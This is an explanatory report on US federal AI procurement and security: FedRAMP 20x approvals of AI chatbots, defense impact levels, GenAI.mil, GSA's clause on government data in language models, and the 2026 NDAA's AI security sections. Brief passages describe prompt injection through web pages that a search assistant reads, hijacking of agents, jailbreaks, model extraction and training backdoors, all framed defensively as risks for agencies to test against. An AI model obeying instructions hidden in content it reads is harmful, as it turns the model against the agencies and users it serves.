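In August 2025 FedRAMP began to give priority to conversational AI services that federal workers would use routinely. GSA (2025) said that the FedRAMP Board and the council of federal chief information officers had recommended this. FedRAMP (2025) listed five criteria, all of which a service must meet:

- It has business features such as single sign-on, role-based access and real-time analytics.
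- It keeps customers' data separate, and nothing a model learns from a customer's data leaves that customer's environment without permission.
- At least five of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act want it, or the council specifically recommends it.
- Agencies can buy it through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a government-wide purchasing program.
- It can meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

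Companies on this route got extra help before and after approval and could submit outside the normal window. They still had to meet the same submission requirements as other companies in the first 20x pilot, which covered only low-impact services.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was first on the priority list, and Perplexity, an AI search service, was second, as Nazzaro (2025), in *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization*, reported. Google's Gemini for Government has also received a 20x certification. The position in November 2026 was as follows:

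| Service | First 20x certification | Level in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform | January 9, 2026 | Class C, pilot |
| Gemini for Government | January 21, 2026 | Class B, pilot |
| Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform | February 1, 2026 | Class C, full |

The dates come from the marketplace entries for ChatGPT, Gemini for Government and Perplexity. The levels come from *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026), which also reports that nearly 100 products, including one from Anthropic, have started the process.

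Perplexity obtained the first full Class C certification in late October 2026, after holding a pilot one. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that 26 companies received pilot certifications, and that the final rules for Classes B and C require more assurance than the pilot did. ChatGPT's pilot certification is therefore not quite equivalent to Perplexity's full one, although both are labeled Class C.

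Class B is also a narrow approval. Google Cloud tells agencies that its Class B certification for Gemini covers publicly releasable information of minimal sensitivity. The benefits chatbot from the first section could use Gemini under this certification to explain program rules, but it would need a stronger certification to look up claim records. Gemini for Government also has one, FedRAMP High under Rev5, as part of Google's wider cloud (Google Cloud's *FedRAMP overview*).

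### How much faster it was

FedRAMP put ChatGPT on the priority list on September 2, 2025 and certified it 129 days later. The original target was early November, and a government shutdown from October 1 to November 12 may explain part of the delay. Perplexity received its first certification about ten and a half weeks after it was put on the list.

Both approvals were initially low-level. OpenAI (2026) announced a moderate-level approval on April 27, nearly eight months after ChatGPT joined the list. Perplexity took about eleven months to get a full Class C certification, partly because FedRAMP did not open applications for that certification until August 31, 2026.

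FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "operating in crisis" in late 2024, when only a little over 350 services had completed authorization in 13 years. Final authorization at the time took more than a year and sometimes nearly two. The priority route was several times faster than that for low-level approval and perhaps twice as fast for moderate.

But the older route had also become faster by then. In June 2025, FedRAMP (2025) reported that authorization was taking 30 days or less from submission. That figure excludes the months a company spends preparing documents and finding an agency to sponsor it. According to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025), AI companies no longer need a sponsor to enter the 20x process. That change may have helped new companies as much as the automated evidence did.

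### Defense impact levels

The Department of Defense grades cloud services by the most sensitive data they may hold. Its Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide defines four levels, numbered 2, 4, 5 and 6 because the department merged levels 1 and 3 into the others. In outline:

| Level | Data | Separation from other customers | Staff with access | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other noncritical information | Software separation in a shared commercial cloud | Basic background check | Internet |
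| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Stronger software separation | US persons with a fuller background check | The department's unclassified network, through a guarded gateway |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | Hardware kept apart from non-federal customers | As at level 4 | As at level 4 |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret | Hardware also kept apart from unclassified systems | US citizens with a secret clearance | The department's secret network |

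The biggest practical step for an AI company is probably from level 4 to level 5, where it must reserve some of the expensive, scarce chips that run language models for government customers and cannot rent out the spare capacity to anyone else. Level 6 also requires cleared staff and secure buildings. Some large cloud companies already have both, so AI developers often reach these levels through another company's cloud. Claude, for example, is available at level 6 through Amazon's secret region.

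The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, assesses a service for a given impact level and can reuse evidence from FedRAMP. As on the civilian side, an official in the military organization that wants to use the service must then authorize it.

AI complicates a scale based on input data, because its answers can be more sensitive than any document they draw on. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee of Broadcom, in which a military logistics system holds maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, each suitably protected. Someone asks which units will struggle to be ready within 60 days, and the AI combines the sources into a list of weaknesses that no single document contained. A level 5 service could therefore produce an answer that belongs at level 6. The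 department can't prevent this by checking documents one at a time before people upload them.

### GenAI.mil

The department's GenAI.mil platform gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial AI models for office work and other tasks. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, both approved at level 5, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that Gemini also handles level 5 data, but Google's public deployment guidance for Gemini covers only level 4.

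The department had announced on February 9 that it was adding ChatGPT, nearly seven months before staff could use it. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* even listed Grok as already on the platform that month. An announced partnership is therefore poor evidence that a model is approved for a given kind of data.

Officials have given different user numbers for GenAI.mil. In September 2026, James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used it and that about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from the department's top AI official. If both figures count the same thing, they cannot both be current. The 1.7 million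 figure was probably out of date, because *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) had already reported it in early July.

Staff have also built more than 100,000 agents on the platform, and hijacking is a more serious risk for these than for the chat tools.

Mazol said the department would put advanced models on its secret and top secret networks and into special access programs, which restrict access even more tightly. It is less clear how far this has gone. Edwards writes that GenAI.mil already hosts tools from seven companies at "Impact Levels 6 and 7", but quotes the department's AI chief as only "looking at" higher classification levels. The requirements guide has no level 7, and people seem to use the term informally for top secret systems. The June 2026 presidential memorandum covers policy on classified systems.

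### What approval says about the model

A FedRAMP certification is reasonably good evidence that a company controls access to its servers, records changes, monitors its logs and can recover from a failure. It is much weaker evidence that the model will resist an outsider's prompts to misbehave. FedRAMP does not mention language models, prompt injection or adversarial testing in its indicators on access, change management, incident response, logging and supply chains, or in the five criteria for its priority route.

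Some indicators would indirectly limit what a hijacked assistant could do inside the vendor's systems. They require companies to secure the accounts that software uses, grant those accounts permissions only when needed, and restrict outbound network traffic. Another indicator requires companies to automate the testing of changes, which could include security tests of a new model version. But a company could apparently satisfy it by confirming that the new version runs properly, without anyone trying to hijack it.

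The main attraction of Perplexity's service is live web search inside the certified environment, so the model reads pages that anyone on the internet may have written. The certification covers the servers that fetch and process those pages, but a page can carry an attacker's instructions even when the servers handle it correctly. BGR reports that some GenAI.mil users similarly feared that Gemini's default use of stored Google search results could corrupt its answers.

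To learn how often an assistant obeys hidden instructions, an agency therefore has to test it or ask the vendor for results. Simulated workplaces like the one CAISI used for its hijacking tests are a reasonable start. The agency should test with its own tools and permissions connected. OMB memo M-25-22 already requires contracts to allow this kind of testing.

The Department of Defense office that should handle such questions has been understaffed. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in October 2026 that the department's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorized positions as of February. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) adds that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete in April. GAO's report suggests that the department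 has little spare capacity for checks that the cloud approval leaves out, but GAO was not auditing cloud approvals, so the report does not show that anyone approved an unsafe service.

### Does faster review miss risks?

Slow approval can leave agencies with old models. When Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock* announced approvals at FedRAMP High and impact levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, the available versions were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both about a year old. Newer models are often harder to hijack, so the delay is a security problem as well as a practical one.

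Officials also argue that automation reduces repeated work. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025) that a company should be able to go through the process once and then serve many agencies. Continuous evidence also suits AI services because vendors update them often.

Reviewers under pressure may approve products they do not understand. The best-documented example comes from FedRAMP's older, slower process. In the ProPublica investigation *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit."*, Dudley and Burke (2026) found that Microsoft had failed for years to fully explain how one of its government clouds protects sensitive data as it moves between servers. In 2024 FedRAMP's reviewers complained of a "lack of proper detailed security documentation"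 and could not vouch for the product, but the program still approved it. Tony Sager, a computer scientist with a long career at the National Security Agency, called the result "security theater".

In this case, years of review did not produce a sound decision, so a longer process does not guarantee safety. But the reviewers did notice that they lacked an explanation of where the data went. Under 20x, a company might pass its automated checks on individual servers while the path between them remained unclear, unless an assessor asked about it. The assessors' uncertainty about how deeply to test is therefore a more serious concern than the speed of 20x.

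Edwards reports that the Department of Defense is also testing AI agents that handle parts of the authorization paperwork. This could free people to examine the system, but it could equally give the approving official a polished document that nobody has compared with the real system, the weakness that 20x is supposed to fix.

### Use outside the approved services

Approval protects only the information that people put into the approved service. According to Mazol, about 80,000 people in the Department of Defense used generative AI at the start of 2025, mostly through tools built in-house. GenAI.mil gives many more people an approved option. Staff who have a good assistant at work have less reason to paste documents into a public one, which is probably one of the better arguments for approving services quickly.

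Sensitive records can also reach a chatbot through an application that people already use. In MeriTalk's article on the Army, Brandon Dixon of the security company Ent describes a hospitality company whose human resources staff uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after the app added Meta's AI. A government office could have the same problem if a vendor added an assistant to a messaging or document program that the agency had approved without one. A list of banned chatbots would not cover this case. The agency would have to review new features before they reach its staff, or have the vendor leave them off until it has reviewed them.

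## The GSA contract clause on government data in language models

FedRAMP assesses how a company protects its cloud service, but the contract determines what the company may do with an agency's prompts and documents. GAO lists protections for government data among the challenges agencies faced when buying AI. GSA's standard clause on government data in language models, 552.239-7001, took effect in October 2026. It gives buyers wording for the ban on training with government data that OMB's M-25-22 requires, and adds duties on storage, incidents, model changes and foreign control.

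According to the law firm Alston & Bird, GSA wrote the clause for contracts that many agencies order from, including the Multiple Award Schedule. The clause does not automatically apply when an agency buys AI under its own contract.

### From draft to binding clause

GSA circulated a first version of the clause in January 2026 and another in March, according to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026). The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was much stricter with vendors than the current one. It limited contractors to AI developed and produced in the United States and barred any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. The government could use the system for any lawful purpose, and the system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's own policies. GSA added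 that vendors would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights to comply.

On June 17, GSA published a second draft of the clause for comment, in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). GSA limited this version to language models that process government data, replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for US companies, and dropped the term on refusals. Companies and advocacy groups sent more than 75 comments, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

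GSA issued the current version on September 28 as a class deviation, which temporarily replaces part of an agency's purchasing regulations. GSA's buyers must follow the new text instead of the published regulation until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment (Koses, 2026, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*). The clause's wording may therefore change again.

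A company must comply once the clause is in its contract. Buyers must include the clause in solicitations issued on or after October 19 and may add it to existing contracts. GSA scheduled a bulk amendment for November 6 to add it to Schedule contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Schedule holders normally have 60 days to accept such an amendment, and GSA can decline to extend the contracts of those who don't, according to National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026). Some companies that already sell AI through the Schedule may therefore not be bound until January 2027.

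The three versions differ most on these points:

| | March draft | June draft | In force since October 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Language models that process government data, except in common commercial products or incidental uses | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and directly receives or produces government data |
| American-made AI | Required, with foreign components banned | Preferred | Preferred, with protection against foreign government control |
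| Open-weight models | No special terms | No exemption from duties on developers | No exemption from foreign-control terms, unlike fully open models |
| Government's right to use the AI | Any lawful purpose, with no refusals based on vendor policy | Narrower license, without the term on refusals | License to use the model, which the contractor still owns |
| Who must comply | The prime contractor, which answers for every provider of the AI | The prime contractor and four defined types of supplier | The prime contractor and suppliers that do AI work and handle government data |

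### Which purchases it covers

According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026), the clause now applies when the government buys something in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. The clause covers chatbots and agents. It also covers document and productivity tools with a built-in language model, which is one of the few points where GSA widened the clause after June. The June draft would have exempted a word processor with an AI assistant as a common commercial product.

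The clause "self-deletes" if a contractor uses AI only in its own back office, for example to draft invoices, or if the AI is incidental to what the government is buying. The clause then has no effect, even if it is printed in the contract. A contracting officer can override either exception.

Agencies and vendors will probably disagree about whether some features are material or incidental. For example, a vendor might add a summarizing button to a records program that an agency has used for years. The agency did not buy the program for that button, but staff may soon use it on sensitive files every day. An agency that wants protection should state in the order that the clause applies.

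### Ownership and the training ban

The government owns its inputs and the model's outputs. It also owns "custom developments", which are configurations or enhancements made specifically for it. The contractor keeps the underlying model, its earlier products and its own reference material.

Contractors may not use government data to train or improve models unless the contract expressly allows it. They also may not use the data for advertising or sell it to third parties, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). These terms override the contractor's commercial terms, including those a user accepts with a click. The override matters because many AI companies' standard terms give them the right to train on customers' data, as National Law Review warned in the spring.

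GSA also had to decide which logs and usage statistics count as government data. It excluded technical system information but added a definition of "government usage context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal, alone or together, how the government works. The number of questions an office asked on one day reveals almost nothing, but a year of such figures could show when the office was preparing an investigation. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test in July. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’* that she said the definition helps clarify the line.

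An agency usually can't tell from a model's answers whether the developer broke the training ban by training it on the agency's prompts, so the agency depends on the vendor's logs and written assurances.

### Storage, access and deletion

Government data must stay on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorized services unless the contracting officer consents in writing, as MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports. The contractor must keep this data logically separate from other customers' data, which means that software keeps them apart but both may be on the same physical server. The Department of Defense has a higher standard at impact level 5, where it wants separate hardware.

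Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that companies providing hosting, technical support, security or maintenance may access government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A support engineer could presumably open a prompt that had crashed the system, but not browse prompts to see how customers use the product.

During the contract, the agency must be able to export its data in open or standard formats so that it can move to another vendor. At the end, the contractor must permanently delete the data and the custom developments, and document the deletion. According to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the deletion must cover backups, caches, search indexes and fine-tuned model weights. Deleting the weights addresses the risk, described in the first section, that someone could extract sensitive records from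 a model trained on them. The contracting officer can direct otherwise, and may need to if records law requires the agency to keep some of the material.

### Reporting incidents and model changes

The contractor must report a security incident if it affects a language model used in the contract and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. Several deadlines apply, depending on what has happened:

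| Event | Deadline for telling the government |
|---|---|
| Security incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates until resolved |
| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the contractor actually knows of it |
| Adding or replacing a language model | 30 days in advance |
| Model's developer announces its retirement | 5 business days after the developer's notice |
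| Change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or degrades performance | 7 days |

After an incident, the contractor must also preserve evidence for 90 days. It doesn't need to write a separate report if one filed under FedRAMP or CISA rules contains substantially the same information and reaches the contracting officer at the same time. But FedRAMP's deadline can be much shorter than the clause's 72 hours, so a certified company may have to report sooner.

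The 30-day notice gives the agency some time to repeat its tests before a vendor replaces the model. The seven-day rule gives less protection, because the agency may hear of a weaker safeguard only after staff have started using the changed model. A new version that more often followed instructions hidden in email would arguably fall under this rule, but the vendor would first have to notice the change in behavior.

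The contractor must also provide commercially reasonable means for people to oversee the model, intervene and trace what it did. If the system searches documents or acts as an agent, it must make a summary of its recorded steps available. In the March draft, GSA wanted links to every source and the reasons for choosing one model over another. The current duty covers only recorded steps and does not require an explanation of the model's internal reasoning.

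### Foreign control and open models

Contractors must "maximize" their use of systems that are developed, managed and operated in the United States and protected against foreign governments' control or demands for data. After due diligence, they must also disclose whether anyone modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements, such as a censorship law.

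The word "maximize" does not ban foreign models, so a contractor may still be able to offer one if it has a good reason. Other rules exclude certain Chinese models, regardless of what this clause permits. GSA (2026) has also written a supply chain clause, 552.540-71, that is not specific to AI.

GSA distinguishes three kinds of open AI. The developer of a fully open model has published its architecture, weights, code and datasets. An open component is free software whose source code anyone may study and change. The developer of an open-weight model has published the weights but not the matching training code and data. Prime contractors do not have to pass down the terms on foreign origin and control for fully open models or open components, but this exception does not cover open-weight models.

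A plausible security reason for this is that outsiders can search published training data for signs of poisoning, while they can learn much less about how a model will behave from the weights alone. But inspecting a dataset of billions of pages is possible only in principle, and publishing it does not ensure that anyone will do so.

The missing exception may matter less to publishers than to prime contractors. A company that posts weights online and never handles government data does not meet the clause's definition of a subcontractor, so the clause would impose no duties on it. The prime contractor has to find out whether a foreign government influenced the model, but the publisher has no contractual duty to answer its questions.

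### Suppliers, testing and penalties

The prime contractor must pass the relevant duties down to suppliers that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI. GSA took these categories of work from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is otherwise voluntary.

The prime contractor must use "best efforts" to vet these suppliers, and it remains responsible for carrying out the clause. To show compliance, it can use supplier attestations, records of its own checks and existing material such as FedRAMP reports. Most of this evidence comes from the companies, so the government's own tests are an important check.

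The government may run automated assessments of the model for safety, truthfulness, bias and any other factor it chooses. It may also suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the problem, so GSA broadened this power while narrowing much of the rest of the clause.

If the government terminates an order because the contractor failed to comply, the contractor may have to pay for decommissioning the system. Its liability for those costs stops at 25% of the affected order. On a $4 million order, the most it would owe for decommissioning is:

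0.25 × $4,000,000 = $1,000,000

The cap applies only to decommissioning costs. A contractor could also lose business after a serious breach, which may well cost it more.

### One assistant, three companies

Suppose a software company sells an agency an assistant that searches and summarizes the agency's documents. A second company developed the assistant's language model, and a third hosts both the model and the documents in its cloud. The agency wants summaries in its own style and authorizes the developer to fine-tune a copy of the model on 5,000 old memos.

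The software company signed the contract with the agency, so it is the prime contractor. The other two handle government data and do AI work, and the software company must put the relevant terms into its agreements with them.

| Duty | Software company | Model developer | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Uses it only for this contract | Uses the memos only for the agency's copy | Uses it only to run the service |
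| Storage | Makes sure every location is approved | Keeps the memos apart from other customers' data | Keeps files and prompts apart from other customers' data |
| Incidents | Reports to the agency within 72 hours | Alerts the software company | Alerts the software company |
| Model changes | Notifies the agency | Warns of new versions and retirements | Warns before switching versions |
| End of contract | Collects proof of deletion and gives it to the agency | Deletes the memos and the fine-tuned weights | Deletes files, indexes and backups |

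The clause puts the reporting duties in the third and fourth rows on the contractor. The software company needs alerts from its suppliers to meet those duties, so it should write its own alert deadlines into its agreements with them. If the host discovers a break-in at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and doesn't mention it until Thursday morning, the software company may have only one day left to report it. The company could argue that its 72 hours started when it heard the news, but requiring an alert within a few hours would be safer.

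Without the fine-tuning, the developer might only deliver a standard model for the host to run. The developer would then never see the agency's documents or prompts, and the software company would not have to pass the clause down to it. But the software company would still have to tell the agency about a model's retirement or a foreign government's changes, and it would need the developer's cooperation to learn of either. A small software company may struggle to get a large AI developer to promise that cooperation.

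The agency should decide before the contract starts what will happen to the fine-tuned copy. The agency owns the copy as a custom development, but by default it is deleted when the contract ends. To take the customized model to another vendor, the agency has to make arrangements with the developer, because the agency does not own the base model.

### What industry objected to

Nvidia, which makes AI chips and publishes open models, argued in August that the June draft put duties on the wrong companies. The draft would have made a publisher of an open model responsible for protecting government data it might never receive. Nvidia also pointed to a July letter defending open-weight models, which more than 230 companies had signed, including Microsoft, Palantir, Google and OpenAI. The signers argued that closed models are not inherently safe, since outsiders may be unable to detect how those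 models fail.

GSA largely accepted the first argument. Under the current text, duties apply to suppliers only if they handle government data, which is close to Nvidia's principle that obligations should "follow the data". GSA also partly met a request from BSA, a software trade group, to remove the foreign-origin restrictions on open source components.

Palantir, which sells data platforms that run other companies' models, made the opposite complaint, calling it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything another company's model does. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a group of companies that sell to the government, raised similar concerns in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). It noted that contractors generally cannot guarantee a model's neutrality or stop its developer's staff from reviewing content.

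GSA softened some of the duties but did not accept Palantir's main point, and the prime contractor remains responsible. GSA had a reasonable case, because the agency has a contract only with the prime contractor and might otherwise have no one to hold to the training ban. The prime contractor can also choose another model, which the agency often cannot do after it has bought the product. Palantir's objection is stronger for faults that vetting could not reveal, such as a backdoor planted during training.

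Palantir also urged GSA to withdraw the rule, arguing that the agency has no independent authority to issue a government-wide rule. GSA went ahead with a deviation for its own contracts. The objection could come up again during the formal rulemaking. Microsoft shared the concerns about third-party models and declined to comment on the final text.

The Professional Services Council (PSC), which represents government contractors, was more favorable. In its August comments, PSC (2026) welcomed the narrower license, the protection of contractors' intellectual property and a more risk-based approach to foreign ownership. It asked for a clearer scope, narrower government ownership, workable terms for open-weight developers and a phased start. GSA partly met the first three requests. For example, it confirmed that contractors keep general product improvements that do not derive from or reveal government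 data. It did not grant a phased start for new contracts, and the clause took effect only three weeks after GSA issued the final text.

A GSA spokesperson said the changes were meant to reduce duplicate compliance work, clarify definitions and make the clause more workable for commercial companies. The new treatment of FedRAMP incident reports is one example. However, Mondaq notes that the clause still refers to the four types of supplier from the June draft, although GSA has removed their definitions and the separate clauses written for them.

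### The rules on accurate and unbiased output

The clause also regulates what a model tells its users. These rules come from the executive order on political neutrality and OMB's memorandum M-26-04, and they do not protect data or systems from attackers. OMB told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025).

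Both of GSA's drafts contained a detailed version of these "unbiased AI principles", including a ban on building partisan judgments into a model. The current clause replaces most of this with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective when users ask for facts. The model must also acknowledge uncertainty when information is incomplete or contradictory. Tillipman welcomed the change and said it reflected how unworkable the original requirement was.

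The shorter version still requires contractors to provide documents related to the unbiased AI principles on request, and still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but objects that nobody knows exactly what that phrase means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the new version a better balance but warned that an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

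The provisions on testing, suspension and notice of changes apply to both sets of rules. The clause gives an agency the same power to suspend a model whether the model leaks data or an official dislikes its answers. Agencies would do well to record which reason applies, so that the vendor knows whether to fix a security flaw or adjust the model's answers.

A military office that orders a chatbot through GSA could end up with two sets of terms on unbiased output, GSA's and the Department of Defense's, and its contracting officer would have to make sure they agree.

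## The 2026 defense act's AI security framework

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law enacted on December 18, 2025, requires the Department of Defense to set its own security rules for AI. GSA's clause does not automatically apply to AI that the department buys under its own contracts. Section 1512 requires the department to write a security policy for the AI it uses. Section 1513 requires it to write a security framework and then make its AI contractors follow that framework. Both sections are orders to the Secretary of Defense, so a company has no new duty until the department puts one in a contract.

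### A policy for the department's own AI

Section 1512 gave the Secretary 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide security policy for AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in an online database of AI laws, lists seven threats that the policy must address. They are tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, supply chain attacks, and three that are more specific to AI models. In a serialization attack, someone hides harmful code in the file that stores a model, and the code runs when a user loads the file. In model extraction, an attacker asks a model many questions and uses the answers to build a copy. A jailbreak is a request worded so that the model ignores its own safety rules.

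The policy must also cover security throughout a system's life, the use of industry frameworks, standards for testing and monitoring, and staff training. Congress did not specify how strict these requirements should be.

Section 1512 also requires a review of the department's current practices and a report to the House and Senate armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report must cover AI that staff use without authorization as well as approved AI, including models from companies in foreign countries of concern. Section 1532 separately bans certain Chinese models. The report must also identify security gaps and any further legal powers or money the department needs. An honest report would probably be more useful to Congress than the policy, because it would show where existing rules fail.

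### What the framework must protect

Section 1513 starts from a broad definition of the technology to protect. As the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) puts it, the section covers any AI system the department acquires and "all associated components" of its development and deployment. Congress named five kinds:

- source code
- model weights and other numerical parameters
- details of the methods and algorithms used to develop the system
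- the data used in development
- software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy

Protecting only the weights would leave gaps. A rival with the methods and data could train a similar model without stealing the weights, and an attacker with the evaluation software could check in advance whether a tampered model would pass evaluation.

The definition depends on what the department acquires. If an AI developer keeps its strongest model for internal use, the section does not cover that model unless the developer used it to build one it sells to the department. A company could therefore meet the strictest requirements for its military product while protecting a more dangerous internal model less well.

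The duties will apply to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts this technology under "a contract or other agreement" with the department. "Other agreement" probably covers the flexible agreements the department uses for prototypes, which are exempt from most purchasing regulations. The definition does not mention subcontractors. If a cloud company signs the contract and licenses a model from a developer, the developer may have no duty unless the department requires the cloud company to pass its duties on.

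The framework must address cybersecurity and physical security. Congress told the Secretary to cover "all relevant aspects", including insider threats, staff training, supply chain risks such as counterfeit parts and poisoned data, tampering, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems or data. The framework must also cover continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and include an evaluation of commercial monitoring products.

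This list omits prompt injection, which appears in section 1512, though the department could treat it as a form of tampering. It also omits loss of service, which is more surprising because the military increasingly depends on models running on companies' servers. The list is only a minimum, so the department can add both.

### Proportionality and the strictest tier

Section 1513 requires security to be proportional to the national security or foreign policy risk of the technology being stolen or tampered with. Under FIPS 199, by contrast, an agency rates the information in a system. A chatbot that holds only public documents would have a low confidentiality rating under FIPS 199. But if it runs on one of the world's most capable models, section 1513 requires the department to take into account how valuable the model's weights would be to a thief.

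The department must prioritize the "most highly capable" AI systems that are likely to interest attackers, using risk assessments and threat reports to identify them. For those systems, the strictest requirements on contractors must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems".

Congress did not define "highly capable" or "similar". The department could set a threshold based on test scores or training compute, but models improve so quickly that a fixed threshold would soon cover far too many systems or the wrong ones. A list of named models would be clearer but would need regular updates.

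The comparison with national security systems will change little inside the department. Its organizations already have to select controls from the catalog for national security systems even when a system isn't one, according to the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). AI developers would see a bigger change. A company usually trains a commercial model on its own premises, often before the department shows interest in buying it. If a spy copies the weights during that time, strict protection under a later contract comes too late. The definition of covered technology includes components from the development stage, so the department could ask how secure the training was, but it can't improve that security afterward.

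Any extra requirements for this tier should, where feasible, suit all of the department's software, with specific provisions for highly capable AI. The Secretary must also build on existing frameworks, including NIST's SP 800 publications and CMMC, the program for checking contractors' security. CMMC is currently an uncertain basis because the department suspended its second phase in July 2026, according to the Department of War's *About CMMC*. Section 1513 does not specify technical measures for protecting model weights, which other documents describe in much more detail.

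### Tailoring and the cost of delay

To bind companies, the Secretary must amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's purchasing regulation, or take similar action. As far as practicable, the requirements must be "narrowly tailored" to the technology a company handles. They must also reflect whether the company develops, deploys, stores or hosts it.

The Secretary must consider the requirements' costs and benefits for the department, national security and US technological leadership, and make trade-offs between competing requirements transparent. Congress also specifically instructed the Secretary to weigh the security benefits against the downsides of slowing AI development and deployment. These instructions apply to the contract rules, so the department could describe very strict practices in the framework and require companies to adopt only some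 of them.

There is a good case for counting delay as a harm, since it can also weaken security by keeping the military on older models that are easier to hijack. But officials and companies notice a delay immediately, while a theft of model weights may stay secret for years, so an official weighing the two could easily underestimate the theft. The theft also can't be undone, whereas a delayed model still arrives eventually.

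The instruction will probably matter most when the department chooses among safeguards. Requiring two people to approve any copying of weights off a server would take a developer very little time. Requiring a security clearance for every researcher with access to the weights could take months and exclude many of a company's foreign staff. The department would need much stronger evidence of risk to justify the clearance requirement.

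### What the department has delivered

The department's public record on these orders is thin:

| Task | Section | Due | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department-wide security policy | 1512 | June 16, 2026 | Not in the public policy library in July 2026 |
| Report on current practices | 1512 | August 31, 2026 | For two committees; no duty to publish |
| Status update on the framework | 1513 | June 16, 2026 | For the defense committees; no duty to publish |
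| Security framework | 1513 | No deadline | Not in the public policy library in July 2026 |
| Contract rules | 1513 | No deadline | Depend on the framework |

The department's chief information officer keeps the library under the Department of War name. In July 2026 it listed the tailoring guide but had no public text of a section 1512 policy or a section 1513 framework, so contractors who relied on public documents could not prepare for the requirements. The department may still have met the June deadline for the policy, because it could have issued it as one of the library's memos that are open only to people with a department identity card. Congress may also have received the update and the report without their public release.

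The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress set a deadline only for the status update, not for the framework or the contract rules. The firm compares this with CMMC, which began with a provision in the defense act for fiscal year 2020 and took effect only in late 2025. At the same pace, section 1513's contract rules would take effect around 2031, though the department may well be faster because it can now build on existing frameworks.

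### The guide the department already uses

For now, the most detailed instructions are in the tailoring guide, which the department first issued in July 2024 and revised in July 2025. It covers AI systems operated by the department or by contractors acting for it. The guide is guidance, so military organizations can choose which of its suggestions to adopt, but they must still follow the department's binding rules on authorizing systems.

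The guide divides an AI system into a model and an infrastructure layer, which is the servers, storage and networks that host it. Only the infrastructure layer needs an authorization to operate. A team assesses the model and adds the evidence to the infrastructure layer's file, a procedure the department calls "Assess Only". The evidence includes where the model came from, how its developers trained it, the results of scans and security tests, and a list of its software components.

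Suppose an Army office wants to put a newer model on a server that already has an authorization. The security team scans and tests the model and adds the results to the server's file. The office typically doesn't need a new authorization unless the official who signed the existing one decides that the risk has changed enough to require it.

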